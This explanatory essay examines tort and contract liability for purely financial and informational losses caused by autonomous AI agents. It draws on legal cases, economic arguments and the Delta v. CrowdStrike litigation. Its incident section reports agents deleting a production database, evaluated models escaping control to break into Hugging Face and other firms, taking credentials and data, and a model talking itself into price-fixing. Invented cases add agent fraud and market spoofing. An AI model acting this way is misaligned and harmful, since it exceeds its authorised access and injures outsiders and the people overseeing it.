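# Liability for purely economic and informational harm caused by autonomous AI agents

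## What pure economic loss is, and how AI agents cause it

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or damage to the claimant's property. Examples include a lender losing money on a loan she made relying on a careless credit report, and a shop losing a week's trade because a neighbour's wall collapsed and blocked the street. Many legal systems restrict claims for such losses when they were caused by carelessness, partly because one careless act can cause financial loss to a very large number of people.

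Pure economic loss is a much older category than computers, but AI agents have made it more important. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as code, payments or messages, without anyone approving each step. Because agents work on records, accounts and markets, one that goes wrong seldom injures anyone or damages physical property. It is more likely to wipe a database, misstate a fact, empty an account or copy a file. Much of this is informational harm, which comes from false, leaked, deleted or wrongly accessed information and involves no bodily injury or physical damage. Informational harm and pure economic loss overlap but are not the same. The lender suffered both, because it lost money through false information, but a person whose private messages leak may lose no money.

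### Tort, negligence and contract

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue the wrongdoer for compensation, whether or not the two ever had dealings with each other. Fraud is a tort that requires a guilty state of mind. Negligence is the tort of carelessness. In English and American law, the claimant (the person who sues) must prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a given person about a given kind of harm. Without one, a negligence claim fails, however careless the defendant was. A driver owes other road users a duty to take care not to injure them, but whether the driver also owes a duty to businesses that lose custom in the traffic jam after a crash is a separate question. Most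 disputes about pure economic loss are about whether such a duty exists.

Two other doctrines can make people liable without proof of their own carelessness. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, as when a manufacturer's defective product injures a user. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. It fits AI agents awkwardly because an agent is not a legal person and so cannot commit the wrong that vicarious liability requires.

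In contract, by contrast, the parties choose what they owe each other. If one breaches, the other can ordinarily recover lost profits as well as repair costs, unless the terms cap or exclude them. But under the rule of privity, normally only the parties can sue on the contract. If a software supplier breaches its contract with an accounting firm, the firm can sue the supplier. The firm's clients, whose tax returns are filed late as a result, normally cannot, because their contract is with the firm. They would have to sue the supplier in tort, which generally does not compensate purely financial loss.

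### The severed power cable

The standard illustration is a road contractor who carelessly cuts through an electricity cable. The power company owns the cable, so it can claim the cost of the repair and usually also the income it lost while the cable was out of service. That lost income is consequential economic loss, meaning financial loss that follows from injury to the claimant's body or damage to the claimant's property. A nearby factory loses its electricity supply and stands idle for a day, but none of its machines is damaged. The factory's loss is pure economic loss because it lost only money and did not own the cable. Under a restrictive rule, it recovers nothing from the contractor, even though anyone who digs near a cable can foresee that cutting it will interrupt someone's business.

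If the factory had had metal in its furnace when the power failed, and the metal had solidified and been ruined, the factory would have suffered property damage too. It could usually claim for the ruined batch and the profit it would have made on that batch. The lost profit on batches it never started would still be pure economic loss, even though the same accident caused it. The classification does not depend on the amount at stake, so a cheap cable repair counts as property damage even though a month's lost production does not.

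When an AI agent deletes a database, the firms that depend on it are in the same position as the factory that depended on the cable. It is less clear whether the database's owner is in the same position as the power company, because deleting a file leaves the disk that held it in working order, and legal systems differ on whether the data on the disk is property.

### Developer, application provider, deployer, outsider

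An agent usually involves several businesses. The developer trains the underlying AI model. The application provider builds a product on that model, such as a coding or shopping agent. The deployer is the person or firm that sets the agent to work for its own purposes. An outsider has no contract with any of the three and may not know that an agent is involved. In August 2026, an agent at an Australian gym erased a stranger's reservation to help its owner, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* (2026). The stranger was an outsider in this sense, though the stakes were tiny.

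The developer has a contract with the application provider, which has a contract with the deployer. One company can have more than one of these roles. For example, a developer that runs its own model in a test is also the deployer. Firms outside this chain, such as the cloud company that stores the deployer's data, can also contribute to an accident. A deployer's customer can sue the deployer in contract, but that claim is worth little if the deployer is a small company that the same accident has ruined. The developer and the application provider are more likely to have money, but the customer has no contract with them and is in no better position to sue them than someone with no contract at all.

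### Three events of 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage their reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live copy its customers relied on, along with the backups stored beside it. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that this took nine seconds. The newest backup he could restore was three months old, so all reservations and sign-ups since then were missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them.

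Anthropic had developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor supplied the coding agent, PocketOS deployed it, and Railway, a cloud company, hosted the data. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS. Crane said the failure "cascaded down to people who had no idea any of it was possible". He blamed Cursor and Railway, put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility, and said he had contacted lawyers.

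His post is an injured party's account, written about thirty hours after the event. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported, and changed its interface so that deletions of this kind can be reversed for 48 hours. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, presents the episode as a problem that better safeguards can solve. Recovering the data did not undo Saturday's interrupted trade or the many hours of emergency work, which for the rental firms are pure economic loss, just like the idle factory's.

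In the second event, in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. The company found no tampering with the platform's public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace the credentials, hire outside forensic specialists and have its staff work around the clock. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

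Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later reported that the agents had also run their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Modal Labs, another technology company, said that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems too, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said the agent took control of an application that one of Modal's customers was running there. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services, actively using two and only reading the contents of the other two. It is hard to say what money the owners of those accounts lost, beyond the trouble of checking and changing their passwords.

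Two lawsuits against OpenAI followed, neither filed by Hugging Face. In September, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in San Francisco under California's anti-hacking law (Gil, *OpenAI Faces First Lawsuit Over Rogue AI Agents That Hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). It bases its right to sue on the staff time and resources it diverted to respond to the incident. The harm it claims is purely financial, since nobody had accessed its computers. In November, California's attorney general sued, alleging unsafe testing that included more than 80 escapes from control (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

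OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three intrusions by its Claude models into outside systems, and in September Anthropic added a fourth, from January. The losses were uneven:

- A company whose name resembled that of a fictional target had credentials and several hundred rows of production data taken. Its application had 433 users. The model downloaded their email addresses, collected chat histories and deleted one user's account.
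- Fifteen outside systems ran a malicious package that a model had published. One of them belonged to a security vendor, and the model used credentials from it to enter the vendor's database.
- A third company had an internet-facing application compromised, until the model concluded that the target was real and stopped.
- In the January case the model harvested credentials from a third party's machine, changed its settings and read the personal information of one individual.

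None of these victims had agreed to take part in a test. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything, so their expenses began when Anthropic told them and they had to find out what had happened and fix it. A firm that never learns its database was copied spends nothing on an inquiry, although its customers' details are just as exposed.

In its July report, Anthropic attributed the events mainly to a misconfiguration that left a test environment open to the internet. In its September report, it concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic was describing the models' behavior, but in law recklessness is a person's state of mind, so this finding does not by itself identify anyone who was legally reckless.

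### Five invented cases

Neither Crane nor Hugging Face gave a monetary figure for the damage, and real incidents mix several kinds of loss, so the five cases below are invented. Their figures are round numbers for comparing legal rules and are not estimates of what such accidents typically cost.

In Case 1, which is modelled on PocketOS, an agent deletes a firm's database. Rebuilding it costs the firm $150,000, and the firm's 40 clients each lose $5,000 of trade. The clients' losses total $200,000, more than the firm's own, and bring the combined loss to $350,000. If the firm deployed the agent itself, it has a contract with the application provider. If the agent was a stranger's, the firm may have no contract with anyone responsible. Either way, the clients have a contract only with the firm. Their $200,000 is pure economic loss on any view, but whether the firm's $150,000 is too depends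 on whether the deleted data counts as its property.

In Case 2, the false assurance, a business's agent wrongly tells a stranger that a borrower is solvent. She lends the borrower money and loses $60,000. She is not a customer and has paid nothing for the information. No property is damaged, and nobody meant to mislead her. Her claim depends on whether the business owed her a duty of care over what its agent told her.

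In Case 3, the unrequested fraud, a shopkeeper tells an agent to keep the shop profitable, and the agent deceives a stranger out of $40,000. If an employee had done this, the law could identify a human who lied, but here the only human instruction was innocent. Such behaviour is plausible. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a business evaluation after describing the practice as unethical.

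In Case 4, the cancelled orders, a trading agent learns to place orders that it will cancel before anyone can fill them. The orders mislead other traders about supply and demand, a practice known as spoofing when a person does it on purpose. A thousand traders lose $300 each, and the agent's deployer gains $300,000. Because the deployer gains exactly what the traders lose, this is a transfer, and society as a whole loses little or nothing. Each trader's loss is also too small to give them much reason to hire a lawyer.

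In Case 5 (the copied records), an agent enters a firm's systems and copies customer records. Every file is still there and every machine still works. The firm spends $80,000 on an inquiry to establish what the agent saw and took, much as Hugging Face had to bring in forensic specialists. That sum doesn't include what the customers have lost by having their details in someone else's hands, and some of them may never lose any money as a result.

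## The case for leaving financial loss where it falls

A restrictive rule would leave the 40 clients in Case 1 to bear their $200,000 loss, even if someone had carelessly given the agent too much access and could easily have foreseen the result. Robert Rabin, a law professor at Stanford, has written of American courts' "near-universal unwillingness" to compensate accidental losses of this kind. Some defenders of the rule say money matters less than life, limb and property. *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort* (Gómez and Ruiz, 2002) answers that money's lower rank might justify weaker protection but does not explain why there should be none. The more serious arguments are practical and concern the number of possible claimants, victims' ability to protect themselves by contract or insurance, and the fact that one business's lost sale is often another's gain.

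### Liability without a knowable limit

Physical damage is usually contained, but financial loss spreads through people's dealings. A firm that loses income buys less from its suppliers, who then buy less from theirs, so one careless act can hurt people several steps away. The size of each loss is also hard to foresee, since someone who follows bad investment advice may put in $100 or $1 million. In the 1931 New York case *Ultramares*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

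The worry is partly that claims would swamp the courts and partly that liability would be unfair to defendants. A business that cannot estimate its exposure cannot price its product sensibly or decide whether the activity is worth the risk. Rabin thought the cases showed judges' "deep abhorrence" of penalties out of proportion to the wrong. According to Schwartz's *Economic Loss in American Tort Law* (1986), Rabin generally favoured compensation apart from that concern.

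Jane Stapleton (2002), in *Comparative Economic Loss*, replied that the part of the loss a defendant must pay for can be knowable even when the total is not. Drawing on decisions from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, she set two conditions for allowing claims. The law needs a good reason to compensate a particular group of victims and no one else, and someone in the defendant's position must be able to estimate the size of that group and of its claims. Suppose a company responsible for lighting a road tunnel carelessly lets the lights fail, and the tunnel closes for six hours. The law has a good reason to favour the drivers stuck in the queue over the businesses they were going to visit, because the closure harmed the drivers directly. But Stapleton would still refuse the drivers' claims, because the company can't estimate how many drivers there would be without knowing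 whether the lights will fail at 3 a.m. or in the rush hour.

Other groups pass both tests. When a dredger damaged an oil pipeline, the High Court of Australia allowed a claim by the pipeline's only user, which did not own it. In another Australian case, *McMullin v ICI*, an insecticide contaminated cattle. The court held that the manufacturer owed a duty to those who had owned or held contaminated cattle or meat, but not to hauliers and abattoirs that had only lost business.

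A similar line in Case 1 would include the 40 clients whose records were in the deleted database and exclude those clients' suppliers. The firm knows how many clients it has, but a stranger whose agent broke in does not, and the developer may not either. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for applying tort law to agents, would treat an agent's log, a timestamped record of its inputs, tool calls and changes to systems, as the main evidence in such disputes. A log can show afterwards whose records an agent destroyed, but it does less to meet Stapleton's second condition, which depends on what the defendant could have estimated beforehand.

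Physical harm can also lead to large numbers of claims. Stapleton points out that the law already accepts very extensive liability for physical harm, and that American courts refuse claims over poor-quality products even when only one buyer has lost money. Gómez and Ruiz add that courts now handle pollution, product and fraud suits with hundreds of claimants, while many disputes about pure economic loss involve only one. They accept the argument about numbers for small, scattered losses, such as when a household loses telephone service for an afternoon, because a court cannot easily tell who would have made a call. The traders in Case 4 also lost small sums, but trading records would show who dealt and at what price.

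### Contract as the place to allocate risk

A firm buying software can pay more for a supplier that accepts responsibility for lost profits, or less for one that does not. If the firm chooses the cheaper supplier and tort law still lets it recover lost profits, the supplier bears a risk it was not paid to take. Stapleton, though a critic of the general bar, accepts this argument where the claimant is a powerful business. She cites a New Zealand court's refusal to give commercial claimants more through tort "than they were prepared to pay for in contract".

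The economist Mario Rizzo extended the argument to victims who have no contract with the wrongdoer. In the cable example, the idle factory could negotiate a lower electricity price, or a promise of compensation, from the power company. The power company would then recover that cost from the contractor, who would still pay for the whole loss, but in one lawsuit instead of hundreds. In Case 1, the clients would claim from the firm under their contracts, and the firm would claim the full $350,000 from whoever was responsible.

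Schwartz found a chain of this kind in *J'Aire*, a 1979 California case. A building contractor finished work on a restaurant's premises late, and the restaurant lost business. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, but the state's Supreme Court let it sue in negligence. Schwartz objected that the restaurant could have sued its landlord under the lease, and that the landlord could probably have recovered the loss from the contractor. The restaurant had not sued the landlord because it wanted to stay on good terms. It then lost at trial because it could not prove that the contractor had been careless, which a claim under the lease would not have required.

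None of this helps someone who has no contract with the party that caused the loss. The lender in Case 2 had no agreement with the business whose agent misled her, and the company that Anthropic's model mistook for a fictional target could not have bargained over a test it didn't know about. Gómez and Ruiz note that even where there is a contract, a customer on a utility's standard terms has almost no chance of negotiating a clause about its own likely losses.

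Rizzo's chain also works only if the first victim has a good claim. If a stranger's agent deletes the firm's database and the law does not treat the data as property, the firm may have no claim to which it can add its clients' losses. The clients can then recover only from the firm, which may be insolvent.

Stapleton thinks the useful question is whether the claimant could realistically have obtained protection. In *Wilkins v Dovuro*, an Australian importer sold canola seed that contained the seeds of unfamiliar weeds, and the government made farmers pay to eradicate them. The court allowed the farmers' claim, partly because nobody would expect a farmer to negotiate a warranty against this. By the same reasoning, a bank that deploys an agent should find it harder to recover than a small car rental firm whose supplier deploys one.

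### Insurance and cheaper precautions

A car rental firm knows what losing a Saturday's bookings would cost it, but the company that trained the model behind its booking software does not. The firm is therefore better placed to choose the right amount of first-party insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. A developer would need liability insurance, which pays claims by other people, and its insurer would have to guess at the finances of businesses it does not know. Gómez and Ruiz find the clearest statement of this argument in Rabin's work.

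Victims can also often reduce the loss cheaply. A rental firm could save a copy of the next day's bookings every evening, and PocketOS would have lost much less with a recent backup. Full compensation might weaken their incentive to prepare for a loss and to limit the damage afterwards.

But first-party insurance moves the loss from the victim to the victim's insurer, and the careless party still pays nothing. For this reason, Stapleton does not count it as an appropriate form of self-protection. Gómez and Ruiz argue that the cheapest insurer should bear the loss only where liability would not make anyone more careful. After an ordinary house fire, the insurer pays the owner and takes over her claim against the person who started it (subrogation), so that person can still be made to pay. If the law gives the victim of a financial loss no claim, her insurer has no claim to take over.

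Suitable insurance may also be hard to find. Bussani, Palmer and Parisi note in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss* that standard fire policies pay for interrupted business only if a fire caused the interruption. Such a policy would not cover an interruption caused by a deleted database. Backups help with deletion, but they do not help a person an agent has deceived or a firm whose customer records it has copied.

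### Losses that are other people's gains

In *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982), William Bishop argued that much pure economic loss costs society nothing. If an accident blocks the road to one store, shoppers may buy the same goods from another. The first store's lost profit is then a transfer to the second, and the accident's cost to society is mainly the cost of clearing the road.

Bishop's argument matters because damages affect how people behave. In the economic analysis of accidents, a person who must pay for all the harm an activity does to society, and no more, has reason to take the right amount of care. The first store can sue for its lost profit, but the defendant cannot collect the second store's gain. A defendant who pays full damages therefore pays more than society lost, and may spend too much on precautions or give up a useful activity.

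In Case 1, the firm's $150,000 rebuilding bill is a cost to society because it uses up labour that could have done something else. Suppose the clients' $200,000 is lost profit, and half of it goes to rivals with spare capacity and no extra costs. The private loss is $350,000, but $100,000 of that is a transfer, so the social loss is $250,000. A safeguard that removed a 1% chance of the accident would be worth $2,500 to society, but a defendant liable for the full $350,000 would pay up to $3,500 for it.

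Barring the clients' claims produces an error in the other direction. The defendant would pay only the firm's $150,000, which is $100,000 less than the social loss. Which rule comes closer depends on how much of the trade goes to rivals:

| Share of clients' lost profit that rivals gain | Social loss | Full damages exceed it by | Damages for the firm alone fall short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $350,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
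| Half | $250,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| All | $150,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

If the law also denied the firm's own claim, the defendant would pay nothing and would fall short by the whole social loss.

Rizzo (1982), in *The Economic Loss Problem*, complained that Bishop's article had so many qualifications that its basic thrust could be very unclear. One of those qualifications favours liability, because victims experience a transfer as a real loss and will spend money to avoid it. If their precautions cost more than extra care by the defendant would, making the defendant pay may be the lesser evil.

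Later economists have narrowed the range of losses that count as harmless transfers. Schweizer (2006), in *Tortious Acts Affecting Markets*, modelled an accident that temporarily shuts down one firm. If the firm is a monopolist, society loses more than the firm does, because no rival picks up its trade and its customers suffer too. In a perfectly competitive market, rivals can replace the lost output, but society still loses more than the firm if the rivals' costs rise as they produce more. The firm generally loses more than society only between these extremes, where competition is imperfect, and even there society still loses something.

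Schweizer also showed that overpayment need not distort behaviour under a negligence rule. If courts set the standard of care correctly, a defendant that meets it pays nothing and so has no reason to take more care. The extra $100,000 in Case 1 would then not distort incentives under negligence, but it would under strict liability, where a defendant pays even if it took care.

*The core of pure economic loss* emphasises that spare capacity also costs money. A rental firm has to pay for the extra cars it keeps for busy days, while the cars of the firm that lost its bookings stand idle. Counting both costs, the paper finds a real social loss in most cases of pure economic loss. The $250,000 in Case 1 is therefore probably too low. It also leaves out any loss to customers, who may have chosen the original firm because it was closer or better.

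The transfer argument also does not match the line the law draws, because the law compensates some losses that are another party's gain. If a contractor damages a shop's own building, the shop may lose customers to a rival, yet it can usually recover the lost profit as consequential loss. When a lawyer botches a will and the money goes to the wrong relative, the loss is entirely a transfer, but many courts compensate the intended heir.

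Bussani and colleagues would therefore redraft the rule to bar recovery only for "a purely private economic loss". A court applying it would have to find out where the missing customers went, whether they came back later and what it cost to serve them. Stapleton doubts that anyone can do this reliably, and accuses the judge and economist Richard Posner of assuming whatever facts made each decision look efficient.

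### When one fault reaches thousands of firms

Suppose the fault in Case 1 occurs in a widely used agent and deletes the databases of 1,000 similar firms on the same day. The private loss is $350 million, spread over the firms and their 40,000 clients. This scale strengthens the worry about indeterminate liability, because the developer could hardly have known whether a fault would affect ten firms or 10,000. However, an application provider has a list of its subscribers and can limit what each agent can access, whereas a road contractor has no list of the factories that depend on a cable. A defective drug can also injure thousands of people, and their number does not excuse the manufacturer.

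The contract argument is weaker for small deployers, because a provider with millions of users will rarely negotiate with one of them, though a large bank may still get its own terms. The provider can spread an expected loss across its users through its prices. For ten million paying users, $350 million comes to $35 each, but the provider has to collect that money before the accident.

Insurers can pay large claims out of many small premiums because most policyholders do not suffer a loss at the same time. When the same fault causes many losses at once, both the victims' insurers and the developer's liability insurer lose that protection. The risk of shared faults therefore gives no clear reason to prefer one kind of insurance over the other.

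Bishop's argument is weakened most, because it depends on rivals staying open. If their booking systems run on the same agent and fail on the same morning, customers have nowhere else to go. The 1,000 accidents would cost society $250 million if half the lost trade moved to rivals, but the full $350 million if none of it did. Damages for every victim would then no longer exceed the social loss.

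## United States: no general duty to protect strangers' money

American lawyers use the name "economic loss rule" for two rules. Under the stranger rule, someone who carelessly causes financial loss to a person they have no dealings with usually owes that person nothing. Under the contract rule, courts leave the financial losses of people who buy or use a product or service to contract law. If a firm's coding agent deletes the firm's database, the contract rule governs the firm's claim against the agent's supplier, and the stranger rule governs claims by the firm's clients against that supplier. Tort law is mostly state law, so the details vary by state, but the leading cases come from New York and from federal maritime law.

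### Strangers

In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by companies that had chartered a steamship but did not own it. Dry dock workers had carelessly damaged the ship's propeller during maintenance, and the charterers sued the dock over the two extra weeks they went without the ship. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that someone who damages another person's property is not liable to a third party merely because the third party had a contract with the owner that the wrongdoer knew nothing about. "The law does not spread its protection so far," he wrote. The charterers were in much the same position as the factory that depended on the severed cable.

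A federal appeals court reaffirmed the rule in *Testbank* in 1985. Two ships had collided near New Orleans and spilled a toxic chemical, and the authorities closed the waterway for almost three weeks. Shipping companies, marinas, seafood businesses and tackle shops brought 41 lawsuits. The court rejected the claims of everyone who had suffered no physical damage. The trial judge had allowed only the claims of commercial fishermen to proceed, whom American courts often treat as an exception.

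*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the source of Cardozo's warning about indeterminate liability, applied similar reasoning to careless statements. An accounting firm audited a rubber importer and supplied 32 copies of a certified balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The balance sheet put the importer's net worth above $1 million when the company was insolvent. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. New York's highest court held that the accountants owed Ultramares no duty of care, so the lender could not recover for negligence, but the court let it try to prove fraud.

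The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow but need not. Under section 1 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm* (2020), people have no general duty to avoid unintentionally causing others economic loss. Later sections list the situations in which a duty exists. By contrast, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury normally owes a duty of care.

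In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan illustrates how far the rule goes with a hypothetical parrot. Its owner, a famous stock trader, carelessly lets it escape, and it starts making plausible remarks about the markets. Someone buys shares because of these remarks and loses money. The owner could have foreseen this but is not liable to the buyer, because the two have no special relationship. Ramakrishnan argues that current law treats the developer of a deceitful AI agent like the parrot's owner, and that courts should create a duty for such cases.

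### Buyers and users

In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the turbines on four oil supertankers malfunctioned, injuring nobody and damaging only themselves. The companies that had chartered the ships sued the manufacturer for more than $8 million to cover repairs and income lost while the ships were out of service. A unanimous Supreme Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty, under negligence or strict liability, to prevent a product from damaging itself.

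The Court reasoned that a buyer whose product merely breaks has lost the benefit of a bargain, a loss that warranties are meant to cover. If a commercial buyer could also sue in tort, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote, "contract law would drown in a sea of tort". New Jersey's Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in 1965 by letting the buyer of a defective carpet sue the manufacturer directly for the carpet's lost value. Blackmun thought this approach left no realistic limit on damages. *East River* binds courts only in maritime cases, but most states have adopted some version of its rule.

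The rule does not cover damage to "other property", meaning property that was not part of the product. In *Saratoga Fishing v. Martinac* (1997), a fishing boat with a defective hydraulic system caught fire and sank. The boat's first owner had added a skiff and a net, which the Supreme Court treated as other property, so their loss was recoverable in tort. A customer database is not part of the coding agent that deletes it, so a firm in Case 1 could argue that the agent damaged other property, if the law treats data as property at all.

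Courts disagree about whether software is a product, but much the same rule applies to services. Under section 3 of the Restatement, one party to a contract generally cannot sue the other in tort for economic loss caused by negligence in performing the contract. That section may cover a coding agent sold as an online subscription even if *East River* does not.

### Exceptions, and where they stop

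Negligent misrepresentation is the main exception for false statements. Under the Restatement, a business that carelessly gives false information for others to use in their transactions can be liable to people who reasonably rely on it. The duty extends only to the person or limited group the business means to guide, or knows its customer means to guide. Cardozo had allowed such a claim in *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), nine years before *Ultramares*. A seller of beans hired public weighers and told them to give the buyer a copy of the weight certificate. They overstated the weight, and the buyer paid too much. The weighers knew who would rely on the certificate and for which sale, whereas the accountants in *Ultramares* had supplied 32 copies of a certified balance sheet that could have gone to anyone.

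States draw this boundary in different places. In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), New York made accountants liable to a third party only if they knew the particular purpose of their report, intended that known party to rely on it, and did something that linked them to that party. California adopted the Restatement's limited group in 1992. New Jersey's Supreme Court went much further in 1983, making auditors liable to anyone foreseeable who received their report from the client for a proper business purpose, but the legislature overrode that rule for accountants in 1995.

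Professionals such as lawyers and accountants also owe their clients a duty of care in tort, even though the loss is usually financial and the two sides have a contract. Courts have generally not imposed this duty on software suppliers. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a company that had bought a computer system for its accounts asked a federal court in New Jersey to recognise "computer malpractice". The court refused, observing that technical complexity and importance to business do not by themselves subject work to greater liability. A lawyer who files an agent's faulty work is still responsible to the client, but the company that supplied the agent is not necessarily responsible too.

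The exception with the greatest potential for strangers came from California. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the case of the restaurant and the late building contractor, the state's Supreme Court found a special relationship between two parties without a contract. It weighed six factors:

- how far the contractor's work was meant to affect the restaurant
- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it was that the restaurant had suffered harm
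- how closely the contractor's conduct was connected to it
- how blameworthy that conduct was
- whether liability would help to prevent future harm.

Most of these factors would favour the 40 clients in Case 1. A supplier of database agents can foresee that its users keep their clients' records, and few steps separate the deletion from the lost trade.

Forty years later, in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court rejected most of that argument. A storage well near Los Angeles had leaked natural gas for almost four months. Thousands of residents moved out temporarily, and local businesses lost customers. The businesses sued the gas company, and the court held unanimously that the company owed them no duty to prevent purely economic losses. The court read *J'Aire* as a case about a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. The contractor in *J'Aire* had been renovating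 the restaurant's premises, but the gas company was not storing gas to benefit nearby businesses. Foreseeability alone did not create a duty, partly because the court saw no workable line between the businesses that sued and everyone else who lost money when the residents left.

The clients in Case 1 fall somewhere between the restaurant and the shops. If the firm bought an agent specifically to manage its clients' bookings, the clients could say that the purchase was meant to benefit them. They could hardly say this about a general coding agent that happened to have access to the database, still less about a stranger's agent. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a borrower complained that his bank had mishandled his request to change the terms of his loan. The California court also refused to use the *J'Aire* factors to avoid the contract rule, and left him to his remedies under the contract.

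The result can depend heavily on which state's courts hear the case. In 1981, a punctured rail car in New Jersey leaked a flammable chemical, and the authorities evacuated the area, including an airline's terminal at Newark airport. The airline lost 12 hours of business. The state's Supreme Court let it sue in *People Express v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), holding that a defendant owes a duty to an identifiable class of people if it should know that its conduct is particularly likely to harm them. New York's highest court was much stricter in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods* (2001). Part of an office tower's wall had collapsed, closing the surrounding streets, and a delicatessen had to shut for five weeks. It recovered nothing, because the court could find no principled way to distinguish it from the many other businesses that had also lost money.

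Florida's Supreme Court limited the economic loss rule to product cases in 2013, but a stranger who sues there must still show that the defendant owed a duty of care. New Jersey's approach is the most promising for the clients in Case 1, because an application provider that can see whose records its agent handles could identify the class it puts at risk.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, reset 40,000 servers by hand and put its out-of-pocket losses at over $500 million. The facts resemble Case 1, although the software was not an AI agent. A supplier's change to a customer's machines stopped the customer's business without breaking any hardware.

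Delta and CrowdStrike's June 2022 contract capped liability and excluded consequential damages. Delta Air Lines' *Complaint* (2024), filed in a Georgia state court, therefore combined a breach of contract claim with tort and statutory claims, including gross negligence, fraud, product defect and computer trespass. If a claim outside the contract succeeded, Delta might avoid the cap.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's request to dismiss the case and found Delta's general arguments against applying the economic loss rule unpersuasive. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) quotes her as writing that one of them "would eviscerate" the rule. Both companies were large and sophisticated and could have agreed to exclude the rule.

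She nevertheless let two of the main claims proceed. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, and the judge held that Delta's allegations were enough to support a claim of gross negligence. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) explains that the computer trespass claim rested on Delta's decision not to receive automatic updates. If CrowdStrike installed the update anyway, it may have knowingly entered Delta's computers without permission.

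Reports differ on whether Delta's fraud claim was dismissed. CRN and Transportation Today report that it was, but The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a narrower version survived, over an alleged false promise not to create an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. The Star's account better fits the judge's remark that the claim was "more limited than the claim Delta has alleged". Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

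The judge accepted the economic loss rule but let the trespass and gross negligence claims continue. The trespass claim is easier to reconcile with the rule, because a Georgia statute forbids entering someone's computer without authority, whether or not the parties have a contract. The nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion also relied on an anti-hacking statute. The gross negligence claim is harder to reconcile with the rule and may yet fail. Georgia judges can dismiss a case at this stage only if they are certain that the claimant could not win, so the order did not decide that CrowdStrike had done anything wrong.

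The size of any award is equally unsettled. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit it to "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. In its accounts for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the parties were still exchanging evidence. It also recorded $18.1 million of quarterly expenses, after insurance, connected with the outage and related matters, which is more than its lawyer expects it to owe Delta.

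Delta's passengers were closer to the position of the clients in Case 1. Travellers with delayed or cancelled flights sued CrowdStrike in a federal court in Texas for negligence and public nuisance, seeking the cost of new flights, hotels and missed work. They lost in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) shows that the trial judge held that the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrode their state-law claims, just as it would have if they had sued the airlines. Because he did not rely on the economic loss rule, the case leaves open what would happen to hotel guests whose bookings disappeared in a similar failure.

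### Cases 1 and 2, defendant by defendant

In most states, the likely results are as follows.

| Claim | Likely result |
|---|---|
| **Case 1, the firm's own agent** | |
| Firm against application provider | Contract claim, up to any cap; a tort claim is uncertain |
| Firm against developer | No contract; a tort claim only if the data counts as other property |
| Clients against firm | Contract claim, if the terms allow it and the firm can pay |
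| Clients against application provider or developer | No claim |
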